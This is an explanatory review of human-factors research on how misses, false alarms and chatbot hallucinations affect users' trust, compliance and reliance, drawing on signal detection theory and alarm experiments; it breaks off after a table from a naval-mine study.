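# How hallucinations affect users' trust, compared with misses and false alarms in automation

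## What do miss, false alarm, hallucination and trust mean?

Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied for decades how errors by automated systems that inform people change users' trust in those systems and their use of them. Most of the older work concerns alarms and detection aids, which can err in two ways. A smoke detector gives a false alarm when it sounds because someone burnt the toast, and it misses when it stays silent during a kitchen fire. Chatbots built on language models, which are programs that generate text in response to a request, can also make an error that neither term obviously covers, which researchers call a hallucination. For example, a chatbot may answer a legal question by citing a court case that does not exist, with a believable name and date.

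The cook standing over the toaster knows within seconds that there is no fire, and the household with the silent detector learns of the error when it discovers the fire. But an invented citation looks like any other, so a reader who doesn't look it up may never learn that the case is fictional. Users have no reason to trust a system less because of an error they never discover, however much harm it does, so hallucinations may affect trust differently from the errors in the older experiments.

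### The four outcomes, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory models yes/no decisions under uncertainty. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and diagnosticians then applied it widely (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*). An event is either present or absent, and the system either gives an alert or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

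| | Event present | Event absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System gives an alert | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct silence (correct rejection) |

Medical writers call the same four outcomes true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

Errors happen because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind, so any rule for sorting such readings will misclassify some.

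Two separate properties of a detector, its sensitivity and its criterion, determine how many errors it makes and of which kind. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the event from its absence, and it is high when the ranges of evidence for the two barely overlap. The usual measure, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. A d′ of zero means that the detector cannot tell the two apart. The criterion is the amount of evidence the detector requires before it gives an alert. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard the separation of these two properties as the theory's main contribution to psychology, because a raw hit rate mixes them up. A detector may have a high hit rate because it discriminates well or because it gives alerts on very little evidence.

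Moving the criterion trades one kind of error for the other. Swets and colleagues give figures for a radiologist reading mammograms. If she recommends further tests whenever she puts the probability of cancer above 5%, she might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If she lowers the criterion to 2%, she catches 95 of the cancers but wrongly flags 50 of the women without cancer. She is no better at reading mammograms than before, and would need higher sensitivity to reduce both kinds of error at once.

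The best criterion depends on how common the event is and how much harm each type of error does. It should be stricter when the event is rare and more lenient when a miss would be disastrous. In safety-critical work, the harm from a miss usually matters more than the rarity of the event. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few events as possible, which gives operators a great many false alarms.

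### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Take 1,000 cases, of which 50 contain the event. The detector has a hit rate of 90%, meaning that it gives an alert in 90% of the cases with the event, and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it also gives an alert in 10% of the cases without it. The counts are:

- 45 hits and 5 misses among the 50 cases with the event
- 95 false alarms and 855 correct silences among the other 950

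The detector gives 140 alerts in total, of which 45 are true. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 45/140, or 32%. The share of silences that are correct is the negative predictive value (NPV), here 855/860, or 99.4%. So about two-thirds of the alerts are false, even though most people would call this detector good.

The reason is the size of the two groups. Ten per cent of a large group (950) outnumbers 90% of a small one (50). Written out with the base rate, which is the share of all cases that contain the event:

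PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

This detector produces equal numbers of true and false alerts when the base rate is 10%. Below that, most alerts are false. If the same 50 events were spread over 10,000 cases, there would still be 45 hits, but 995 false alarms, and the PPV would drop to about 4%. To raise the PPV to 90% in the original 1,000 cases with the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

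*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) identified this problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that even if a warning system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false.

Moving the criterion changes the proportions but does not remove the problem. The table varies only the criterion and keeps sensitivity at the example's value (a d′ of about 2.6), on the standard assumption that both distributions of evidence are normal and equally wide. Counts are rounded.

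| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 49 | 1 | 290 | 660 | 14% | 99.8% |
| As in the example | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 | 32% | 99.4% |
| Strict | 35 | 15 | 19 | 931 | 65% | 98.4% |

The strict setting doubles the PPV and triples the misses. The NPV hardly changes, because silence is usually correct when the event is rare.

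PPV and NPV matter more for trust than the hit rate does, because they are closer to what a user experiences. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can form a more or less accurate picture of how often alerts and silences turn out to be right, but not of the technical properties behind them. An operator's picture of a detector therefore depends partly on how common the event is where the detector is installed. Wiczorek and Meyer gave some participants an alarm system with a d′ of 2.6, practically the same as in the worked example. Half of the products in their simulated quality-control task were faulty, so 90% of the alerts were true. In a factory with 5% faulty products, only about a third of the same system's alerts would be true, and its operators could reasonably think much less of it. Laboratory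 results on alarms may therefore not apply in the field, since experimenters often make the event far more common than it would be in practice.

### Compliance and reliance

A person can respond both to an alert and to the absence of one. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that these might be two distinct dimensions of trust in a warning system, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting on an alert as if it were true, for example by leaving the house when the smoke detector sounds. Reliance is treating silence as proof that nothing is wrong, for example by going to bed without checking the stove because the detector is quiet.

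For a user who reasons correctly, compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. False alarms lower the PPV and misses lower the NPV, so false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. In the worked example, such a user would check each alert carefully, unless ignoring a true one would be very harmful, and would worry little when there was no alert. Real users may not separate compliance and reliance so neatly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) are among those who tested whether they do, in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

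"Reliance" has different meanings in research on automation and on language models. Meyer uses it for what the user does when the system has produced nothing. It can also mean using automation at all, and Wiczorek and Meyer use it in both senses within one article. In studies of language models, it normally means acting on an answer, which is closer to what Meyer calls "compliance". Two papers may therefore both report that errors "reduced reliance" but have measured opposite things, so each paper's definition is a better guide than the term itself.

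### Trust as an attitude

Trust is an attitude, distinct from compliance and reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

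Researchers therefore measure trust separately from compliance and reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer asked participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and calculated compliance and reliance from the same people's decisions with and without the system's advice.

People's reported trust in a system does not always match how they use it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review cases in which people reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work manually, and others in which people reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. They conclude that researchers who want to predict what people will do should study behaviour directly. Lee and See think that trust is worth studying as one of several causes of behaviour, and that defining it as behaviour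 would confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. Both positions require distinguishing trust from use. Researchers cannot infer from a lower trust rating that people have stopped using a system, or from continued use that they trust it, since someone with a deadline may distrust a chatbot and still paste in its answer.

### Hallucination, omission and abstention

A hallucination is plausible generated content that is presented as if it were true but is false or unsupported by its source. Researchers have used both criteria, falsity and lack of support, and have not settled on one.

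*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead use the term for plausible falsehoods, though they acknowledge the definition based on lack of support. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) again describes hallucination in terms of support, as content that is "not fully grounded or verifiable".

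The difference matters for trust. Suppose a model summarises an article about a politician and adds her correct year of birth, which the article never gave. This is a hallucination by the test of support but not by the test of truth, and a reader who looked up the year would be reassured. Hallucination rates from studies that used different tests are therefore not comparable.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of the false kind. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong but in the form of a correct answer. Someone who asked only once would not see that the answers conflicted, and would have no visible reason to doubt the date.

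How easily a user could catch a hallucination depends partly on where the evidence against it lies. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source that the model was given. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome. A reader with the document at hand can find the error by comparing the two. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, and detecting it often takes outside knowledge or a fact-check. The invented court case belongs here, since nothing in the user's question or in the chatbot's answer gives it away. (Usage varies on this too. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or external reality, which would exclude the politician's correct birth year.)

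Omission and abstention are easy to confuse because both leave the user without some information. An omission is needed content that the answer leaves out while still looking complete. For example, a summary of a drug leaflet might list the doses but drop the warning about alcohol. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a reply such as "I don't know", so the user can see that information is missing. Abstention is the main alternative to hallucinating when a model lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it, because a benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know" rewards guessing.

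It is debatable whether a hallucination counts as a false alarm, a miss or something else. Errors of every kind can also be divided into noticed errors, which the user recognises as errors at the time, and missed errors, which the user does not. A missed error differs from a miss, which is the system's failure to signal an event that is present. A false alarm can also be a missed error. For example, Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors as alarms that an operator cannot cross-check. If such a detector sounds for no reason, and the operator clears the building and never learns what the fire crew found, the operator may go on believing the alarm was true. By contrast, a lawyer who looks up the invented case before filing has noticed the hallucination. How likely the user is to notice an error depends on the kind of error and on the tools, time and knowledge the user has for checking.

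## How did misses and false alarms change behaviour in experiments before chatbots?

Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence led to a testable prediction that false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Dixon and colleagues say that Meyer's 2001 and 2004 papers implied, but did not quite state, that the two responses are independent in this way. Later researchers argued mostly about whether they are.

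A short calculation shows why a user who reasons correctly would keep the two apart. Suppose that an alert has sounded, that ignoring a true alert costs L, and that responding to a false one costs R. Responding is the better choice when

PPV × L > (1 − PPV) × R

If L is 20 times R, the operator should respond as long as more than about 5% of alerts are true. The NPV does not appear in the inequality because the error rate of silences does not affect an alert that has already sounded. When there is no alert, precautions are worthwhile if (1 − NPV) × L > NPV × R, and the PPV does not appear for the same reason. A household that stops relying on its smoke detector's silence because toast sets off the alarm is therefore making a mistake, since a detector that sensitive is, if anything, more likely to sound in a real fire.

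### The cry-wolf effect

Operators comply with alerts less after repeated false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may respond more slowly, often because they check first, or ignore alerts altogether.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews several experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms. In one, published by Bliss and colleagues in 1995, just under 10% of participants followed an all-or-nothing rule, ignoring an alarm system that was right 25% of the time and always responding to one that was right 75% of the time. A common alternative is probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alerts that are true. This is less accurate. If 70% of alerts are true, someone who responds to a random 70% of them makes the right choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for someone who responds to every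 alert.

Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, with PPVs from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check alerts, they ignored many from systems with a low PPV. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort, but they ignored more again when the workload on their other task was heavier. Without a way to check, participants ignored nearly all alerts only when the PPV was 50% or lower. Ignoring alerts at those PPVs is correct if a needless response and an ignored true alert are equally harmful, so some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may be good judgement. It becomes dangerous when ignoring a true alert does far more harm than responding needlessly.

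### Simulated aircraft and a difficult gauge

Compliance is fairly easy to measure, since an experimenter can record whether and how fast a person responds to an alert. Reliance is harder because a person who relies on the alert system's silence does nothing. Experimenters therefore often give participants a second task. Someone who does not rely on the silence has to keep checking the monitored gauges and does worse on the second task.

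Dixon and Wickens reported two such experiments in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets and watched system gauges for failures, while an imperfect aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. According to Schuler, the imperfect aids correctly reported ten failures and either gave five false alarms or missed five failures, so they were 67% reliable. False alarms were associated with poorer monitoring of the gauges, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks, much as Meyer would predict.

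Schuler takes this as evidence that the two effects were relatively independent. Dixon and Wickens, writing with Jason McCarley soon afterwards, were less sure. They say that misses had affected only reliance and that false alarms had appeared to affect both reliance and compliance, but that there was too little statistical power to settle the question. An eye-tracking follow-up by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also suggested that false alarms affect both. It compared pilots who had no aid, a perfect aid, or a 60%-reliable aid prone to either misses or false alarms. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, which only misses should do if the responses are independent. This study also had little statistical power.

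So Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed an experiment with far more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge for readings outside a permitted range. The researchers made the gauge hard to read on purpose, so that checking it took mental arithmetic. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure, in one of four groups:

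- no aid
- a perfect aid
- an aid with 40 hits, 32 false alarms, 8 correct silences and no misses
- an aid with 8 hits, 32 misses, 40 correct silences and no false alarms

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether their response was correct.

| Group | Tracking error before any alert or failure | Seconds to report a failure after a true alert | Participants' sensitivity to failures (d′) |
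| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 131 | 0.91 (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 98 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Aid with false alarms | 243 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Aid with misses | 182 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

(The text of the 2006 technical report attaches 131 to the perfect aid and 98 to no aid. It also states that the perfect aid seemed to help, so the table assumes that the two numbers are swapped.)

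Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. People whose aid missed 32 failures responded to its alerts as fast as people with a perfect aid. False alarms made people respond about four times slower than with a perfect aid, and slower than with no aid.

The tracking error is the evidence that reliance and compliance are not independent. Dixon and colleagues measured it in the first seconds of each trial, before any alert or failure, when a person relying on the aid's silence could have ignored the gauge. The error was about two and a half times as high with the false-alarm-prone aid as with the perfect one, and the difference remained when they looked only at trials with no failure and no alert. They concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance and harm overall performance more than misses do. The second conclusion rests on the gauge task, because the difference in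 tracking error between the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids could have been due to chance.

Their data on participants' answers complicate the first conclusion. When the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, participants correctly reported no failure 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid and 82% for the miss-prone one. So false alarms hardly changed what participants concluded from the aid's silence, although they changed where participants directed their attention.

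People may also watch the gauge for a reason that has little to do with distrusting the aid when it is silent. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert in 72 of 80 trials, and nearly half of those alerts were false, so someone who expected to have to judge an alert within seconds might sensibly read the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt it, because early reading should have made responses faster and they were slower. But a person can look early and still need to look again. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that false alarms may be easier to notice than misses, an explanation that Rice and McCarley pursued in 2011.

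### Less extreme aids

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) objected that earlier experiments had used extreme predictive values. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid had a positive predictive value of 56% and a negative predictive value of 100%, and the miss-prone aid had the reverse. Most real systems make both kinds of error. The difference between the effects of false alarms and misses might have arisen because each aid combined one poor predictive value with one perfect one.

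They tested 60 students on a task modelled on luggage screening. Each student saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and decided whether it contained a 3, which it did half the time. In some blocks, a red or green cue appeared beforehand to signal "threat" or "no threat". In two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. In the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

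The measures came from signal detection theory. The researchers calculated each person's criterion, c, from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of that person's own decisions:

c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations, and a lower criterion, c, means the person is more willing to report a threat. Compliance is the criterion without cues minus the criterion after a red cue. Reliance is the criterion after a green cue minus the criterion without cues. For example, a person with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a c of 0. If red cues raise these figures to 90% and 50%, c falls to −0.64, so compliance is 0.64. A compliance or reliance of zero means the cue did not shift the criterion.

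Compliance was above zero in both groups with the same PPV and did not differ significantly when the NPV changed. Reliance, however, depended on the PPV. It was present when 95% of the red cues were right and absent when 75% were, although 90% of the green cues were right in both groups. The asymmetry therefore appeared again with aids that made both kinds of error.

By behaving this way, participants in every group did worse than they would have done by following every cue blindly. In the groups where one type of cue was only 75% accurate, participants working without cues had a d′ of about 1.0 in the first block and 1.4 in the third, which corresponds to roughly 69% and 76% correct with a neutral criterion. A green cue that was right 90% of the time was therefore better evidence than their own unaided judgement, but participants with the lower PPV gave it no weight on average.

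The groups had only 15 people each, so the study could easily have overlooked a small effect of misses on compliance. The study is better evidence that false alarms can lower reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear missing a threat more than they fear responding needlessly, so any loss of confidence in a system lowers reliance first. They cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey. Schuler reports that cutting the PPV from 90% to 70% in that experiment reduced unchecked compliance by about a quarter, and that a smaller cut in the NPV, from 98% to 93%, reduced unchecked reliance by about as much.

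### When participants could look again

Operators can often check a signal before accepting or overriding it. Wiczorek and Meyer's 2016 paper, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, added this option to a similar digit task. Seventy-two students saw each image for one second together with a cue, and could then give up 2 points to see it for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

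Of the three aids, the neutral one had a PPV and an NPV of 80%, the false-alarm-prone one had a PPV of 60%, and the miss-prone one had an NPV of 60%. Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system. The rest did the same task, described as sorting tissue into types A and B with a decision aid.

In the cancer version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid often re-checked both kinds of cue, while students with the miss-prone aid mainly re-checked the "no target" cues, the same asymmetry as before. In the tissue version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid re-checked much less and treated both kinds of cue about the same. The description made no such difference with the other two aids.

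The statistics support only part of this. The effect of the description did depend on the type of aid, but the test for whether the aids produced different patterns across the two cues was not significant. That part of the result therefore rests on differences between averages in groups of about 12. Wiczorek and Meyer advise caution. With the neutral aid, students also re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even though both were right 80% of the time. That fits the idea that people are especially afraid of missing something, and false alarms alone do not easily explain it.

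### A case where more false alarms helped

In a 2007 experiment, student pilots did better when their alert system made more false alarms and fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe describe the experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying and watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles. Twelve pilots had an alert system that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. Another twelve had one that made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

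Pilots with the second system detected conflicts far better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. The alert system was only slightly better, with a d′ of 1.54 against 1.33 for simple on/off alerts. A modest cry-wolf effect delayed responses by up to about a second in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped, since a conflict is easier to judge once the aircraft are closer, but they say they cannot fully explain such a large gain. The two systems were also tested in separate experiments with different pilots.

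This result is compatible with that of Dixon and colleagues because the two teams compared different things. Dixon and colleagues added false alarms while keeping misses at zero, whereas Wickens and Colcombe moved the alert threshold, so their extra false alarms came with fewer misses. Meyer's hypothesis predicts better tracking when misses become rarer, and that improvement might have hidden some harm to reliance from the false alarms. The pilots' results are more useful to designers choosing a threshold, because no designer can add or remove one kind of error at will, but they provide little evidence about whether false alarms lower reliance by themselves. Wickens and Colcombe also warn against extending their advice to systems where most alerts are false, since about 70% of the alerts in their study were true.

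### Was it trust that changed?

Most of these researchers measured what people did and interpreted it as trust. Wiczorek and colleagues, for example, describe compliance and reliance as two types of trust. If that is right, a false alarm should lower people's trust in alerts, a miss should lower their trust that silence means there is no problem, and each loss of trust should cause the change in behaviour that researchers measured.

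In Chancey's doctoral study, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), 88 participants did a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system. Everyone used a version that was 90% reliable and one that was 60% reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others, and half of the participants worked under high risk. They rated their trust on three grounds taken from Lee and See: how well the system performs, how it works (its process), and what its designers meant it to do (its purpose).

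Chancey used mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. Trust would mediate the effect of false alarms on compliance if a higher false-alarm rate lowered trust ratings and if, among people who faced the same false-alarm rate, those who gave lower ratings tended to comply less. If behaviour changed without this pattern in the ratings, something other than trust probably caused the change.

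*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reports behaviour that followed Meyer's hypothesis more closely than in the earlier experiments. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. An ordinary non-significant test would have left open whether the study was just too small to detect mediation. Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

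Their explanation is that trust guides behaviour only when a person faces an obvious choice and recognises a risk. An alert presents such a choice because the operator must decide whether to respond. Without an alert, operators face no obvious choice, so they may start to check the gauges more often without judging whether the system deserves trust.

A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a change in trust. Suppose a door sensor misses one break-in in five, and a guard starts walking past the door every hour. He may think less of the sensor, or he may have known its limits from the start and be following a sensible routine. Participants in the study by Dixon and colleagues knew before the first trial that their aid would miss failures. They could have watched the gauge more closely for that reason alone, without losing trust in the aid.

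*The Role of Trust as a Mediator* reports a smaller experiment, with 44 participants and the same two reliability levels. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not on how fast they reacted. This makes the same problem worse for response times, because much of the evidence for the cry-wolf effect in the gauge experiment consists of slow reactions.

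Chancey assigned error rates to participants but could not assign trust, so the link from trust to behaviour in the mediation analysis is a correlation, and some other trait of the participants could explain it. Under high risk, false alarms had an indirect effect on reliance, through participants' views of how the system worked, even though the overall effect of false alarms on reliance was not significant. Wiczorek and Meyer likewise found that false alarms affected how students responded to "no target" cues only when the students believed they were screening for cancer. False alarms may damage reliance mainly when people feel that a lot is at stake. Neither study is strong enough to establish this, but it would explain why some experiments find that false alarms affect reliance and others do not.

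### What is firm and what is disputed

The best-supported finding is that compliance without checking rises with the PPV and reliance without checking rises with the NPV. Schuler found both effects after pooling 22 studies in which participants did two tasks at once, and the rates of increase did not differ significantly. Participants checked less as either value improved. Checking seemed to depend more on the NPV than on the PPV, but that difference was only marginal (p = 0.08) and came from a handful of articles. Schuler did not test whether the PPV affects reliance or the NPV affects compliance, so the pooled data cannot show whether each value affects only one behaviour.

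On that point the individual experiments disagree.

| Experiment | Participants | Did false alarms lower reliance? | Did misses lower compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dixon and colleagues | 32 | Yes, judged by tracking error | No |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No |
| Chancey | 88 | Not overall | No |
| Schuler, own experiment | 125 | No | No |

In Schuler's experiment, participants received feedback after each trial and adjusted to alerts and to silences independently. The two larger samples thus favour Meyer's hypothesis, and the two smaller ones count against it. It seems more likely that false alarms lower reliance under some conditions than that the spillover is a chance result, because the tasks, the stakes and the measures of reliance also differed, and the PPV effect found by Wiczorek and colleagues was not borderline (p = 0.004). Nobody has established which conditions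 matter. The evidence that misses do not affect compliance is more consistent, though a weak effect could go undetected in small groups.

Much less is known about trust itself. In the thesis *Type of automation failure* (2004), false alarms lowered trust ratings more than misses did, but this is only one thesis. Schuler used meta-analyses of trust in robots, automation and AI by Hancock and colleagues (2011 and 2021) and Kaplan and colleagues (2021) to guide a literature search, but cites individual experiments when discussing how misses and false alarms differ. This suggests, but does not prove, that the meta-analyses offer no separate estimates for the two kinds of error. Schuler's own pooled analysis separates alerts from silences, but it covers behaviour, not trust.

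## Did those effects depend on people seeing the errors?

In the experiments on misses and false alarms, participants could usually tell easily when the aid had made an error. Some could read the gauge or study the image themselves, some got feedback after every trial, and some were told beforehand how the aid would fail. Dixon and colleagues provided all three. An operator at work may have none of these, so the laboratory results may overstate how much errors damage trust outside the laboratory.

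### Why a false alarm is easier to discover than a miss

An operator who receives an alert knows when to look, and often where. If they look and find nothing wrong, they learn that the alarm was false. A miss comes with no alert, so the operator discovers it only by watching the process independently, or when the damage becomes obvious.

With the detector in the earlier worked example, an operator will find a false alarm in about two of every three alerts checked (95 of 140), but a miss in only about one of every 172 checks of cases where the detector gave no alert (5 of 860). Someone who checks only the alerts will soon know the PPV fairly accurately but have no evidence that the detector ever misses anything. False alarms might therefore hurt trust more than misses simply because people discover more of them.

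Rice and McCarley examined this explanation in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011). They again found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance (in Meyer's sense), and they argued that false alarms attract more attention than misses. The extra harm from false alarms shrank when the aid did not present them as explicit messages. That makes sense if part of the harm comes from seeing an alert on the screen, since a miss displays nothing.

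Visibility probably doesn't fully explain these effects, though. In Wiczorek and colleagues' luggage-screening task, the aid gave an explicit cue for both verdicts and participants got feedback after every trial, so misses were about as easy to discover as false alarms. A lower positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct) still reduced reliance. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* also describes earlier evidence that people use a false-alarm-prone aid less than a miss-prone one even when the two kinds of error look alike.

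That paper's attempt to repeat the finding in simulated baggage screening had mixed results. Participants were quicker to report a target with the miss-prone aid, but neither their response times nor their accuracy showed that false alarms did more harm in general. The rival explanation, a special fear of missing something, could lower reliance no matter how visible the errors are. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards this explanation but say their data are not enough to settle the question.

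### Errors on easy tasks

A miss is also easy to notice when the operator could have done the task unaided. If a person is standing in plain view and the aid reports that no one is there, anyone looking at the picture can see the error.

In two experiments published in 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson gave participants an imperfect aid for detecting targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. The second varied both trial difficulty and the type of error (misses or false alarms). Errors on easy trials damaged trust more than errors on difficult ones, and participants who had seen easy errors also disagreed with the aid more often on difficult trials. Easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites this as a reason to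 doubt that false alarms are inherently worse. Most of the experiments that found them worse used difficult detection tasks, in which people could easily overlook a miss.

Easy errors might hurt more for at least two reasons. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect to easy errors being more noticeable. But an easy error is also stronger evidence that the aid is incompetent. Someone who sees it miss an obvious target may reasonably wonder whether it can find a hidden one. Comparing easy and difficult errors cannot separate these explanations unless participants also find out about the difficult errors.

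In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship away from a collision, with advice on whether to turn left or right. The advice was wrong in 4 of the 32 trials that required a turn. After each trial, students saw a score for how safe and efficient their manoeuvre had been, which gave them some feedback on the advice. The researchers expected people to depend on the aid more when the problem was harder. In the second experiment, however, participants followed it less on harder problems. In their analysis, the researchers traced this to the aid being less reliable on those problems, which reduced people's trust in it.

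This suggests that errors on difficult tasks can also reduce trust, at least when people see the results. It does not contradict Madhavan and colleagues, who compared aids that failed on different problems, whereas this aid did worse as the problems got harder.

### When every error is on display

Müller's own study almost eliminated the problem of noticing errors. Participants judged a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight every person near a railway track. They saw each original image beside the highlighted copy, so they could find anyone the AI had overlooked. In the first of three experiments, 33 people rated 48 sequences of ten images each on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the overlooked people were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and others were in plain sight. The later experiments added false alarms, in which the AI highlighted objects as if they were people.

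Müller had a practical reason to expect that participants would not judge false alarms more harshly than misses here, since a train that fails to detect a person may kill them, while a needless stop mostly causes delay. Across the three experiments, the type of error and its plausibility both influenced the ratings, but where people stood relative to the track influenced them most. Participants rated the AI lower or higher based on the danger to those people, even though the instructions had said it could not judge danger.

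So even people who can see every error seem to judge errors partly by what they could have led to, not just by how many there were. That may be sensible for someone deciding whether to board the train, but it is a poor measure of how well the AI detects people. Participants rated the AI's performance but did not have to depend on it for anything, so the study cannot show whether the same errors would have changed compliance or reliance.

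### Being told about errors in advance

People can also learn about an aid's errors from a description, which can change how they interpret the errors they see. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies of students at Cameron University. Participants with little experience of an automated decision aid considered it trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their use of it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

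An explanation is therefore not a reliable way to match people's trust to an aid's performance. It gives them a reason to excuse errors, and they may excuse a bad aid as readily as a good one.

Telling people how reliable a system is may not make their own estimates accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in a simulated warehouse, where the automation was right 75% of the time for every group. The experimenters told different groups that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. After using it, the groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, even though the second had been given the correct figure. The group told 90% came closest to the true figure. One explanation is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they give too much weight to the errors they see.

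Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave 70 adults an aid for finding naval mines in sonar images. Each participant used the aid at two settings, with 100 images at each, half of them containing a mine. The aid's sensitivity (a d′ of 2.0) and accuracy (83%) were the same at both settings. The predictive values below are calculated from the counts.

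| Setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low false-alarm rate | 39 | 11 | 6 | 44 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 45 | 5 | 12 | 38 | 79% | 88% |

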